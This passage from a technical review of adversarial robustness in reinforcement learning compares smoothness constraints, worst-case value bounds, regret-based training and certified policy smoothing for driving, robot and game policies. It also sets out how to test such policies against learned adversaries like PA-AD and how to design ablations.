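A policy has to keep trying different actions while it learns, and smoothness terms can interfere with this. MACER comes from randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an observation and takes the most frequent action. If that action has probability p_A, it provably stays the same for any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

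R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1, a probability of 92% gives a radius of 0.14, which is about the average for the MACER policy. An attack that changes all 75 inputs by 0.2 has a length of 1.7, so the certificate covers only a small part of what the attacks could do. It also applies only to a policy that averages over noisy copies, and that averaging lowered clean success to about 65%.

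The easiest way to enlarge the certified radius that MACER maximizes is to make the preferred action almost certain everywhere, which ends exploration. With a MACER weight of 0.30 or more, the policy's randomness collapsed within a few iterations. Ahmed used a weight of 0.05 and raised PPO's bonus for random actions from 0.01 to 0.05. MACER also needed its own update step, because training became unstable when a single update combined it with the main loss.

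The published formula counts how often each action ranks highest. Small changes in the network's weights do not change this count, so it gives no gradient. The code presumably uses averaged probabilities instead.

The training adversary can cause the same collapse. In early experiments, Ahmed let the attacks follow the current policy, and the policy's entropy fell below 0.2 within a few iterations, compared with 1.6 for a random choice among five actions. The collapse did not occur with a frozen attacker.

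By contrast, when He and colleagues removed the smoothness constraint in their lane-change experiments, training made no progress with any of five seeds. They suggest that the constraint encourages exploration, which is plausible because a policy that chooses at random in every situation has no divergence between its clean and perturbed outputs.

However, plain SAC also learned the task well, ending training with a return of 120, compared with 121 for the constrained method. SAC has an entropy bonus, which is missing from the constrained method's published equations, so the version without the constraint had neither the constraint nor the bonus. The ablation shows that this learner needs something to keep it exploring, which an ordinary entropy bonus can also provide.

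SAC's divergences under attack were below 0.005, so with a multiplier of 1 the penalty would subtract less than 0.005 from the value, while driving at 25 m/s earns a reward of 0.71 per step. Unless the multiplier or the early divergences were far larger, the penalty also looks too weak to determine whether the car learns at all.

He and colleagues trained the policies in normal traffic and then tested them under attack in three densities:

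| Traffic | Return, SAC → constrained | Collisions, SAC → constrained | Divergence, SAC → constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 169 ± 31 → 181 ± 8 | 0 → 0 | 0.0046 → 0.00006 |
| Normal | 129 ± 20 → 134 ± 13 | 0.70 → 0.55 | 0.0012 → 0.00007 |
| Heavy | 93 ± 27 → 101 ± 13 | 1.80 → 1.40 | 0.0040 → 0.00007 |

The constraint reduced the divergence, its direct target, by a factor of 18 to 78 and kept it below the threshold of 0.0001, even in traffic that the car had not trained in. Its effect on driving is much less clear. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the five seeds, every difference in return is smaller than its standard error.

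The attack was also too weak to show a benefit. In normal traffic, SAC's return under attack was 129, higher than the 120 it had reached at the end of training without attacks. The constrained policies' returns varied less between seeds than SAC's in all three tests, which may indicate steadier results, but they had varied slightly more at the end of training.

More exploration does not by itself make a policy robust. Liu and colleagues tried four weights for the entropy bonus in a version of SAC with a cost limit. For the car in the run task, the cost under attack was highest (168) with the largest entropy weight and lowest (42) with the smallest.

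### Smoothing values learned from recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. Its critic tends to overestimate the value of actions that are rare in the data, so offline methods deliberately keep those estimates low. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, show that keeping estimates low does not make a policy robust. For a walking robot trained with CQL, a widely used offline method, the critic's estimates changed sharply between neighbouring observations, and even tiny perturbations noticeably lowered the robot's performance.

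Adding a smoothness loss to CQL's critic made the robot much more robust, especially against large perturbations. This comparison isolates the effect of smoothing the critic, but it covers only one robot and one dataset.

Smoothing is risky in offline learning because it can spread high values from familiar observations to dangerous ones nearby. Suppose the recorded data contain many crossings with the oncoming vehicle 40 m away, which the critic values at 15, but none at 30 m, where crossing would end in a crash. A smoothness loss pulls the estimate at 30 m up towards 15. RORL counters this in two ways. The first is a smoothness loss that penalises upward errors more than downward ones:

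(1 − τ) · (upward difference)² + τ · (downward difference)², with τ at most 0.5

With τ = 0.2, a perturbed observation adds 3.2 to the loss if its value is 2 too high and 0.8 if its value is 2 too low.

RORL also trains several critics and lowers their value estimates where they disagree. If three critics estimate an unfamiliar action's value at 14, 10 and 6, the standard deviation is 3.3, and each critic's training target is 3.3 below its current estimate. RORL applies this penalty to perturbed observations and the actions the current policy would take on them. It also adds a smoothness penalty on the policy.

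Yang and colleagues report that, without any attack, RORL matched or beat the best existing methods on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks, and used fewer critics than the previous best method. They conclude that robust training can improve clean performance. For a simplified version of RORL with linear value functions, they prove a tighter limit than earlier work on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one.

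The benchmark comparison changes three parts together, so it does not show that smoothing caused the improvement. In the tuning advice published with their code, Yang and colleagues rank the penalty on unfamiliar observations and actions as most important, followed by smoothing the policy and then smoothing the critics. They suggest switching off critic smoothing, which takes a lot of computation, to save time and memory. Much of RORL's clean performance may therefore come from the penalty on unfamiliar data. Smoothing probably helps by guiding how the policy acts between recorded observations, much as SR2L's penalty sped up ordinary learning.

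### A bound on the worst-case cost

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) constrains harm rather than the change of action. Its critic uses the WocaR-RL update with costs in place of rewards, so it assumes the most costly action that an adversary can produce at the next step. Training keeps the resulting worst-case cost below a threshold. The general form of the update takes the maximum over these actions, but the printed learning target takes the minimum. The maximum is the right one to implement, because the minimum would train the critic on the safest action.

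The method targets temporally coupled attacks, in which each perturbation has to stay close to the previous one. A drifting sensor produces errors of this kind, whereas an ordinary adversary can add 5 m to a distance at one step and subtract 5 m at the next. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) reports that such attacks had a notable effect on existing robust policies. The coupling only removes options from the adversary, but the smaller search at each step makes it easier for a learning adversary to find a damaging attack.

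Xu and colleagues limit how much the perturbation can change between steps, and they raise that limit at each step by a fraction α of the perturbation's size. With α = 0.5, a starting limit of 0.01, a first perturbation of 0.01 and an overall budget of 0.05, an adversary that increases the perturbation as fast as the limit allows reaches the full budget two steps later. After five steps, the limit exceeds 0.1, enough for the perturbation to go from −0.05 to 0.05 in one step. Unless the limit resets, only the overall budget then constrains the attack, as in an ordinary attack.

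TCRL adds two constraints on the rewards. One weakens the correlation between successive rewards to make it harder for an attacker to learn a pattern from them, and the other keeps the rewards unpredictable. Across four tasks, Xu and colleagues report up to 190.77 times less cost under coupled attacks and up to 1.34 times more reward.

These figures are best cases, and a ratio of costs becomes huge when the smaller cost is close to zero. By the same measure, training on attacks reduced the cost of Liu and colleagues' car by a factor of about 4,600 in the run task. The figures also describe the whole method, so they do not show how much the worst-case cost limit contributes without the constraints on rewards.

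### Changes in clean and attacked scores

The scores below have different units, so they are comparable only within a row. For path finding, the attacked score is from the worst setting. For Liu and colleagues' robots, it is the highest average cost, so lower is better.

| Study and comparison | Clean score | Attacked score | Isolates a constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed, PPO → Adv-PPO | 95.8% → 96.7% | 2.5% → 59.2% | No, four changes and extra training |
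| Ahmed, Adv-PPO → with MACER | 96.7% → 95.0% | 59.2% → 77.5% | No, other settings and training time also changed |
| Liu and colleagues, car in run task, with smoothness penalty | 561 → 534 | Cost 184 → 14 | Yes, smoothness |
| Liu and colleagues, car in circle task, with smoothness penalty | 447 → 436 | Cost 89 → 126 | Yes, smoothness |
| Liu and colleagues, car in circle task, with training on attacks | 447 → 275 | Cost 89 → 2.2 | No, it isolates training on attacks, with the cost limit in both versions |
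| He and colleagues, SAC → constrained, normal traffic | 120 → 121 | 129 → 134 | No, the entropy bonus also differs |
| Yang and colleagues, CQL → CQL with smoothed critic | Shown as a graph | Higher, most at large budgets | Yes, smoothness of the critic |
| Xu and colleagues, TCRL against other methods | No headline figure | Cost up to 191 times lower, reward up to 1.34 times higher | No, three constraints together |

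None of these comparisons isolates a value bound. The evidence that one helps in isolation still comes mainly from WocaR-RL's ablations.

### Must robustness cost clean performance?

One view is that robustness always lowers a policy's performance when there is no attack, because a policy that prepares for false readings must sometimes act as if a true reading were false. Liu and colleagues make this view precise for tasks where exceeding the cost limit would bring more reward. On these tasks, the best permitted policy is already at the limit, so any attack that raises its cost pushes it over. A policy that stays within the limit under the worst attack also does so without attacks, so it cannot get more reward than the best permitted policy. It must get less, unless an equally good policy resists the attack.

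The opposing view is that the loss of clean performance comes from poor training or excessive caution and can disappear. The clean results of Ahmed and of Yang and colleagues support this view. It must be true if the best clean policy, given any false observation within the attack budget, chooses an action that is also optimal for the true observation. That policy then loses nothing under attack, so there is no trade-off and any clean loss is a fault of the training.

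The path-finding task meets this condition for gradient attacks. Every input is 0 or 1, so an attack with a budget of 0.3 can raise an empty cell to at most 0.3 and lower an occupied one to no less than 0.7. A policy that rounds each input therefore recovers the true observation and acts as it would without an attack. Ahmed deliberately adds no rounding step in front of the policy, so the experiment tests whether training can find a solution that is known to exist. It gives little evidence about tasks with continuous measurements, where an altered observation of one situation can match the true observation of another.

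In the driving example, a car that allows for errors of 5 m and goes only at readings of at least 37 m waits unnecessarily when the true distance is between 32 and 37 m. If all distances up to 100 m are equally likely and each unnecessary wait loses 2 points, the average loss is 0.1 points. If the car has to allow for errors of only 1 m, the average loss falls to 0.02 points. The size of this trade-off depends on how often the car meets ambiguous situations and how many points it loses by being cautious in them. Using memory of earlier readings can reduce the trade-off further.

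Measured losses are often larger than they have to be. Liu and colleagues allowed a cost of 5 under attack, but their attack-trained car averaged only 0.04 in the run task, so it was more careful than necessary. In Ahmed's experiments, the loss depended heavily on the training procedure. Clean success fell by less than 2 points when Ahmed applied MACER to the policy's own experience. It fell from 96.7% to 57.5% when Ahmed instead used MACER to train a new policy on recorded runs of the Adv-PPO policy, because the new policy reached situations that the recordings did not cover.

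A weak baseline can hide a loss in clean reward. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with FOCOPS, another method for learning under a cost limit. In the car's circle task, training on attacks left FOCOPS's clean reward almost unchanged, at 306 compared with 304 without it, while the highest cost under attack fell from 49 to 1.6. But undefended PPO with a multiplier earned 447 on the same task, so the undefended FOCOPS policy was already earning far less reward than the cost limit allowed. Adv-PPO's extra training could also hide a loss in clean reward.

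Clean reward is most likely to fall on tasks where the best behaviour runs close to a limit, such as the circle task, or depends on precise measurements. HalfCheetah seems to be of the second kind, since SA-PPO, WocaR-PPO and VALT all lost clean reward there. The loss can disappear on tasks where true and false observations remain distinguishable, as in path finding. Clean reward can rise where ordinary training falls short of the best policy, as it did for SA-PPO on Humanoid and perhaps for RORL on limited recorded data. This shows that the constraint helped learning, but a better-trained policy without it might still get more reward.

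## Testing a constrained policy

To show that a constraint prevented overfitting to the training adversary, a researcher needs to test two policies, one trained with the constraint and one without it, against attacks that were not used in training.

### A test procedure

The tester should freeze the policy before testing it and choose the training checkpoint without looking at the test results. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained a Hopper policy with a learned adversary and a smoothness penalty. Its reward under the Robust Sarsa attack was 3,181 after 80% of training but 2,244 at the end. A tester who used that attack to choose the checkpoint would report the higher figure.

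Five tests then cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Run the policy without an attack. Compare its return, its collisions and its actions on saved clean observations with those of the unconstrained policy. A loss here points to drift or excessive caution.
2. Add random noise within the budget. A policy that passes may still be fragile, but one that fails cannot cope with ordinary sensor errors.
3. Run one-step attacks, at least one of them directed by a critic. These find observations at which a small error changes the action sharply or for the worse. They miss errors that do harm only several steps later.
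4. Train new adversaries against the frozen policy, starting from random weights and using the training budget. Run the adversary from training as well. The difference between the two scores measures overfitting to that adversary.
5. Change the budget and the kind of attack. Try half and twice the training budget, a slowly drifting sensor, a missing measurement and an adversary with a different reward. This shows whether the policy has adapted to one strength or one kind of error.

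Suppose a constrained car completes its turn in 90% of episodes under the training adversary and 60% under a new one, while an unconstrained car does so in 70% under the training adversary and 40% under the new one. The constraint made the car more robust to both adversaries, but it did not reduce overfitting, because the gap between the two adversaries is 30 points for both cars.

The lowest score across all attacks is only an upper limit on worst-case performance, because a better attack may exist.

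### Learned adversaries against smooth policies

SA-PPO, the smoothness-only version of PPO, shows how much the result depends on the attack. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes, with the same budgets as in the earlier robot experiments. The learned adversary is the one that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, newly trained against each finished policy. PA-AD is the later attack from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*

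| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| Ant | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

On Ant, random noise and the maximal action difference attack did not reduce the reward. The learned adversary cut it by 41% from its clean value, and PA-AD pushed it far below zero. On Walker2d, the policy lost 18% of its clean reward under the maximal action difference attack, 35% under the learned adversary and 77% under PA-AD. It lost much less on HalfCheetah, though its clean reward there was already low.

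Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to two separate weaknesses. A neural network may react too strongly to small changes in its input, which a smoothness penalty reduces. The policy itself may also be a poor choice for an agent with unreliable observations. They illustrate the second weakness with a small grid that contains traps, where the adversary can shift the agent's observed position by one cell. The agent reads its actions from an exact table, so a network's sensitivity can't be the cause when the adversary repeatedly sends it into a trap. A policy with a memory of earlier observations earned a nearly perfect reward against the same adversary.

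On Hopper, SA-PPO was less robust than the policy Zhang and colleagues trained with a learned adversary, at every smoothness penalty weight they tried. At the largest weight, SA-PPO's clean reward fell to 1,436.

### How PA-AD finds stronger attacks

The 2021 adversary has to learn to perturb every measurement, which takes 111 numbers at each step on Ant. PA-AD's learned part, called the "director", outputs only the direction in which to push the action, which takes eight. A gradient search, called the "actor", then finds a perturbation of the measurements that pushes the action in that direction. Fan and colleagues' driving adversary has the same two parts.

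This division does not have to weaken the attack. The researchers prove that at least one of the strongest possible attacks always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction, so the director only has to learn the direction. In practice the search is approximate, so the proof does not guarantee that PA-AD finds the strongest attack. PA-AD also needs access to the policy's internals, which a designer testing their own policy has.

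PA-AD is also easier to tune. The researchers tried 216 settings of each adversary against an undefended PPO policy that earns a reward of 4,472 on Walker2d when it isn't attacked. Only one setting of the older adversary brought the reward below 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. About a fifth of PA-AD's settings brought it below 2,000. A tester who tried ten settings at random would have about a 5% chance of finding the older adversary's one good setting, but about an 89% chance of finding a good one for PA-AD. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training 100 to 200 adversaries against each policy.

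Neither attack is always stronger. A Hopper policy trained against PA-AD scored 2,521 under PA-AD but 1,529 under the older adversary, so a careful test includes both.

An Ant policy gives direct evidence that a policy can overfit to its training adversary despite a smoothness penalty. Zhang and colleagues trained it with the penalty and their learned adversary. It earned a reward of 3,765 under a new adversary of the same type but only 220 under PA-AD. The loss was avoidable, because a policy trained against PA-AD earned 2,986 under PA-AD and 3,694 under the older adversary.

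A larger attack budget can expose a similar weakness. RADIAL-DQN scored 39,102 in the video game RoadRunner without an attack, and 38,214 when PA-AD could change each pixel's brightness by one level out of 255. With three levels, which RADIAL's designers had also used, its score fell to 1,366. By contrast, in BankHeist, where nearly all of SA-DQN's actions were certified at one level, PA-AD did no noticeable damage to it at that budget.

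### When an attack gets through

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, object that a smoothness penalty makes successful attacks rarer but does not make them less harmful. They train policies to minimise regret, the difference between the return without an attack and the return under attack. Computing it exactly would require a search over all possible adversaries, so they use an approximation that adds up over time:

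δ(o, a) = r(o, a) − min r(s, a) + γ · δ at the next step

Here o is what the agent observes, and the minimum is taken over every true situation s within the budget of o. In the driving example, accelerating has a high δ if it would cause a crash at a distance slightly shorter than the one observed, while braking has a δ near zero. The agent can be trained without running any attacks.

Belaire and colleagues tested a simulated car on a multi-lane highway. RAD-DRN and RAD-PPO are the regret-based versions of DQN and PPO. A learned adversary shifted the position of a nearby vehicle by up to about 20% more than the shifts assumed in the regret-based training. A separate gradient attack had a budget of 3/255.

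| Method | No attack | Gradient attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | 24.9 | 15.7 | 3.7 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 28.6 | 15.0 | 2.4 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| RAD-DRN | 24.9 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| PPO, no defence | 22.8 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| RAD-PPO | 21.0 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

RADIAL had the best clean score but did worse than plain DQN under the learned adversary. The objection also applies to value-based training, because WocaR-DQN scored only 6.2 under that adversary despite its worst-case critic.

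A smaller example separates how often attacks succeed from how much they cost. Belaire and colleagues used an attack that acts only at selected moments, and counted how many attempts changed the car's action:

| Method | Attempts that changed the action | Score (about 22 without an attack) |
|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 5% | 4.2 |
| WocaR | 12% | 6.6 |
| RAD-PPO | 10% | 18.0 |
| RAD-DRN | 40% | 9.9 |

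WocaR and RAD-PPO are the most useful pair to compare because attacks succeeded about equally often against both but lowered WocaR's score far more. The RADIAL score is hard to interpret. If the six attempts were made in each episode, at most 30% of episodes contained a changed action. The other episodes, at least 70%, should have scored about 22, which would put the overall average well above 4.2 unless the episodes with a changed action ended far below zero. The scores may cover only episodes in which an attack succeeded.

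The evidence from robot tasks is weaker. Belaire and colleagues replaced the learned adversary with the maximal action difference attack, and on Walker2d RAD-PPO's score of 3,922 was close to RADIAL's 3,895. Some of their baseline scores also look too low. They report 3,414 for a HalfCheetah policy trained against PA-AD and tested under random noise, while *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports 6,215 for the same method, noise type and budget.

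Besides the average return, a tester can record how often an attack substantially changes the policy's action and how much return the policy loses when it does. A smoothness penalty should make these changes less frequent. If each one still causes a large loss, the policy also needs a constraint on the harm they do.

### Guarantees for a whole episode

Certificates like those for SA-DQN and MACER cover single actions. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives a guarantee for a whole episode by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy acts on it. The method works with any policy, including one trained under the constraints studied here.

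Suppose the noisy policy succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks. Under any attack of total size B, it then succeeds with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. With p = 99% and σ = 0.2, the guarantee is 91% for B = 0.2, 63% for B = 0.4 and 25% for B = 0.6. Kumar and colleagues had to extend the theory behind such certificates, because an adversary can watch how the agent reacts to earlier noise and adapt its later perturbations.

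The budget B covers the whole episode. It is the square root of the sum of the squares of all changes to all measurements at all steps. An adversary that shifts 26 measurements by 0.05 at each of 30 steps therefore uses

B = 0.05 · √(26 · 30) ≈ 1.4

At σ = 0.2 the guarantee against this attack is practically zero. A 50% guarantee would require σ of about 0.6, which in the driving example means typical errors of 60 m in the measured distance to the oncoming vehicle. No car could cross safely 99% of the time with errors that large. If the adversary attacks only one step, B is about 0.25 and the guarantee at σ = 0.2 is 85%, but the car would still have to handle random errors of 20 m.

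Long tasks cause the same difficulty. In a version of Pong that ends after one goal, the guaranteed score was higher than an undefended agent's score under an actual attack. In the full game, which is played to 21 goals, the certificate gave no useful guarantee. The certificate must hold even for tasks in which one false reading ruins everything afterwards, but in Pong losing one point hardly affects the next. Kumar and colleagues prove that no better guarantee is possible without assumptions about the task.

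They also attacked their noisy policies and did much less damage than the certificates allowed. They could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. Their attack averages the critic's output over 128 noise samples, while the policy acts on a single sample, so a perturbation that works on average may fail on that sample.

### The minimum ablation

An experiment that compares only an unconstrained policy with one that has both constraints cannot show which constraint helped. At least four versions of the policy are necessary: neither constraint, the value bound alone, the smoothness penalty alone, and both. The left-turn study lacks this comparison.

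All four versions should use the same type of training adversary, budget, number of steps, action scale, entropy bonus and rule for choosing a checkpoint. The researcher should train each version with several seeds and test each finished policy against new adversaries trained to attack it, making the same number of attempts to find a strong adversary for every policy. The researcher should also log the multipliers, because if a constraint's multiplier stayed near zero, the policy was in effect trained without that constraint.

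The following results are invented. They give the percentage of successful left turns at a budget of 0.05, with five seeds per version:

| Constraints | No attack | Training adversary | New adversary | New adversary, each seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97 | 86 | 55 | 52, 61, 48, 58, 56 |
| Value bound | 97 | 87 | 56 | 50, 63, 55, 57, 55 |
| Smoothness | 96 | 88 | 80 | 78, 83, 80, 76, 83 |
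| Both | 96 | 89 | 81 | 79, 82, 77, 84, 83 |

The two constraints together raised success under a new adversary by 26 points, and smoothness alone raised it by 25. The top and bottom rows alone show only the combined gain, so the middle rows are needed to separate the effects. The value bound added one point with or without smoothness, which is less than the standard error of either difference (1.9 points with smoothness and 3.1 without). Smoothness also reduced overfitting, cutting the gap in success between the training adversary and a new one from 31 points to 8. The value bound left this gap unchanged.

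With five seeds, the effect of adding the value bound to smoothness could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 5, so we can't conclude that the bound does nothing. It also has no visible effect on clean driving here, so a designer could reasonably leave it out.

Constraints can also work only in combination. If each alone left success at 55% and both together raised it to 81%, the whole gain would come from their interaction:

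interaction = both − value bound alone − smoothness alone + neither

In the invented table this is 81 − 56 − 80 + 55 = 0, so the effects simply add up.

The 2021 experiments of Zhang and colleagues come close to such a design, where the two parts are adversarial training and a smoothness penalty. All three policies below have a memory, and each score is the policy's lowest across six types of attack, which do not include PA-AD.

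| Training | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,259 | −513 |
| With learned adversary | 3,219 | 716 |
| With learned adversary and smoothness penalty | 3,239 | 3,765 |

On Walker2d the penalty added almost nothing to adversarial training, while on Ant it accounted for most of the gain, so an ablation needs more than one task. The comparison is also not fully controlled, because it lacks a version with memory and the penalty but no adversary, and because on Ant the entropy bonus was ten times larger with the penalty than without it.

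Testing takes more compute than training the four versions. With five seeds and 20 adversaries per policy, the ablation needs 400 adversaries, or about 570 hours on one graphics card at the 1.4 hours that PA-AD took on Hopper. Zhang and colleagues saved time by training 21 policies for each method, ranking them with cheaper attacks, and running the learned adversary only against the middle-ranked one. This tests a typical policy but does not show how often policies fail under the strongest attack.

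### Signs of false success

A gradient attack can fail on a vulnerable policy because the gradient is zero. The driving policy a = 220x − 71, where x is the distance to the oncoming vehicle in hundreds of metres, is clipped so that the car cannot brake harder than −7.6 m/s². At 28 m the formula gives −9.4, so the car brakes at the limit, and a tiny change in the reading does not change the action. A gradient search that starts at the true reading therefore never moves. Yet a reading of 33 m, which is within the attack budget of 0.05 (5 m), makes the car accelerate at 1.6 m/s². A search from several random starting points would find this error, and so would a gradient attack on the action before clipping.

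A directed attack may be too weak to test a policy if random noise does more damage, or if the attack does less damage with a larger budget than with a smaller one. In RoadRunner with a budget of three brightness levels, random noise lowered RADIAL-DQN's score to 23,766, while a 30-step search directed by the critic left it at 39,866. PA-AD lowered it to 1,366.

A policy that hardly reacts to its observations also withstands every observation attack. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent could win a fully predictable video game by memorising a winning sequence of moves, so they used versions in which the agent's moves are partly random. The tester can feed the policy observations recorded in a different episode. If the return stays almost the same, the policy is not using its observations. For the car, a simpler check is to move the oncoming vehicle from 20 m to 60 m away and see whether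 the car switches from waiting to going.

A value bound can appear to hold only because its critic predicts too few collisions. To check this, the tester adds up the discounted collisions in new episodes, under the attack conditions the critic's predictions apply to, and compares the totals with those predictions. The tester should also make this comparison separately for the most dangerous situations, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in the average.

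Averages over seeds can also hide failed runs. Four policies that succeed in 95% of episodes and one that succeeds in 20% average 80%, the same as five policies that each succeed in 80%. Reporting only the best run hides failures completely. Because training was unstable in the game Freeway, Kumar and colleagues trained five policies for each noise level and kept the best. This is reasonable for someone who needs one working policy, since the certification applies to that policy. But the best run alone would be misleading as evidence that a constraint makes training stable. That claim requires the results of every seed, including the runs that collapsed.
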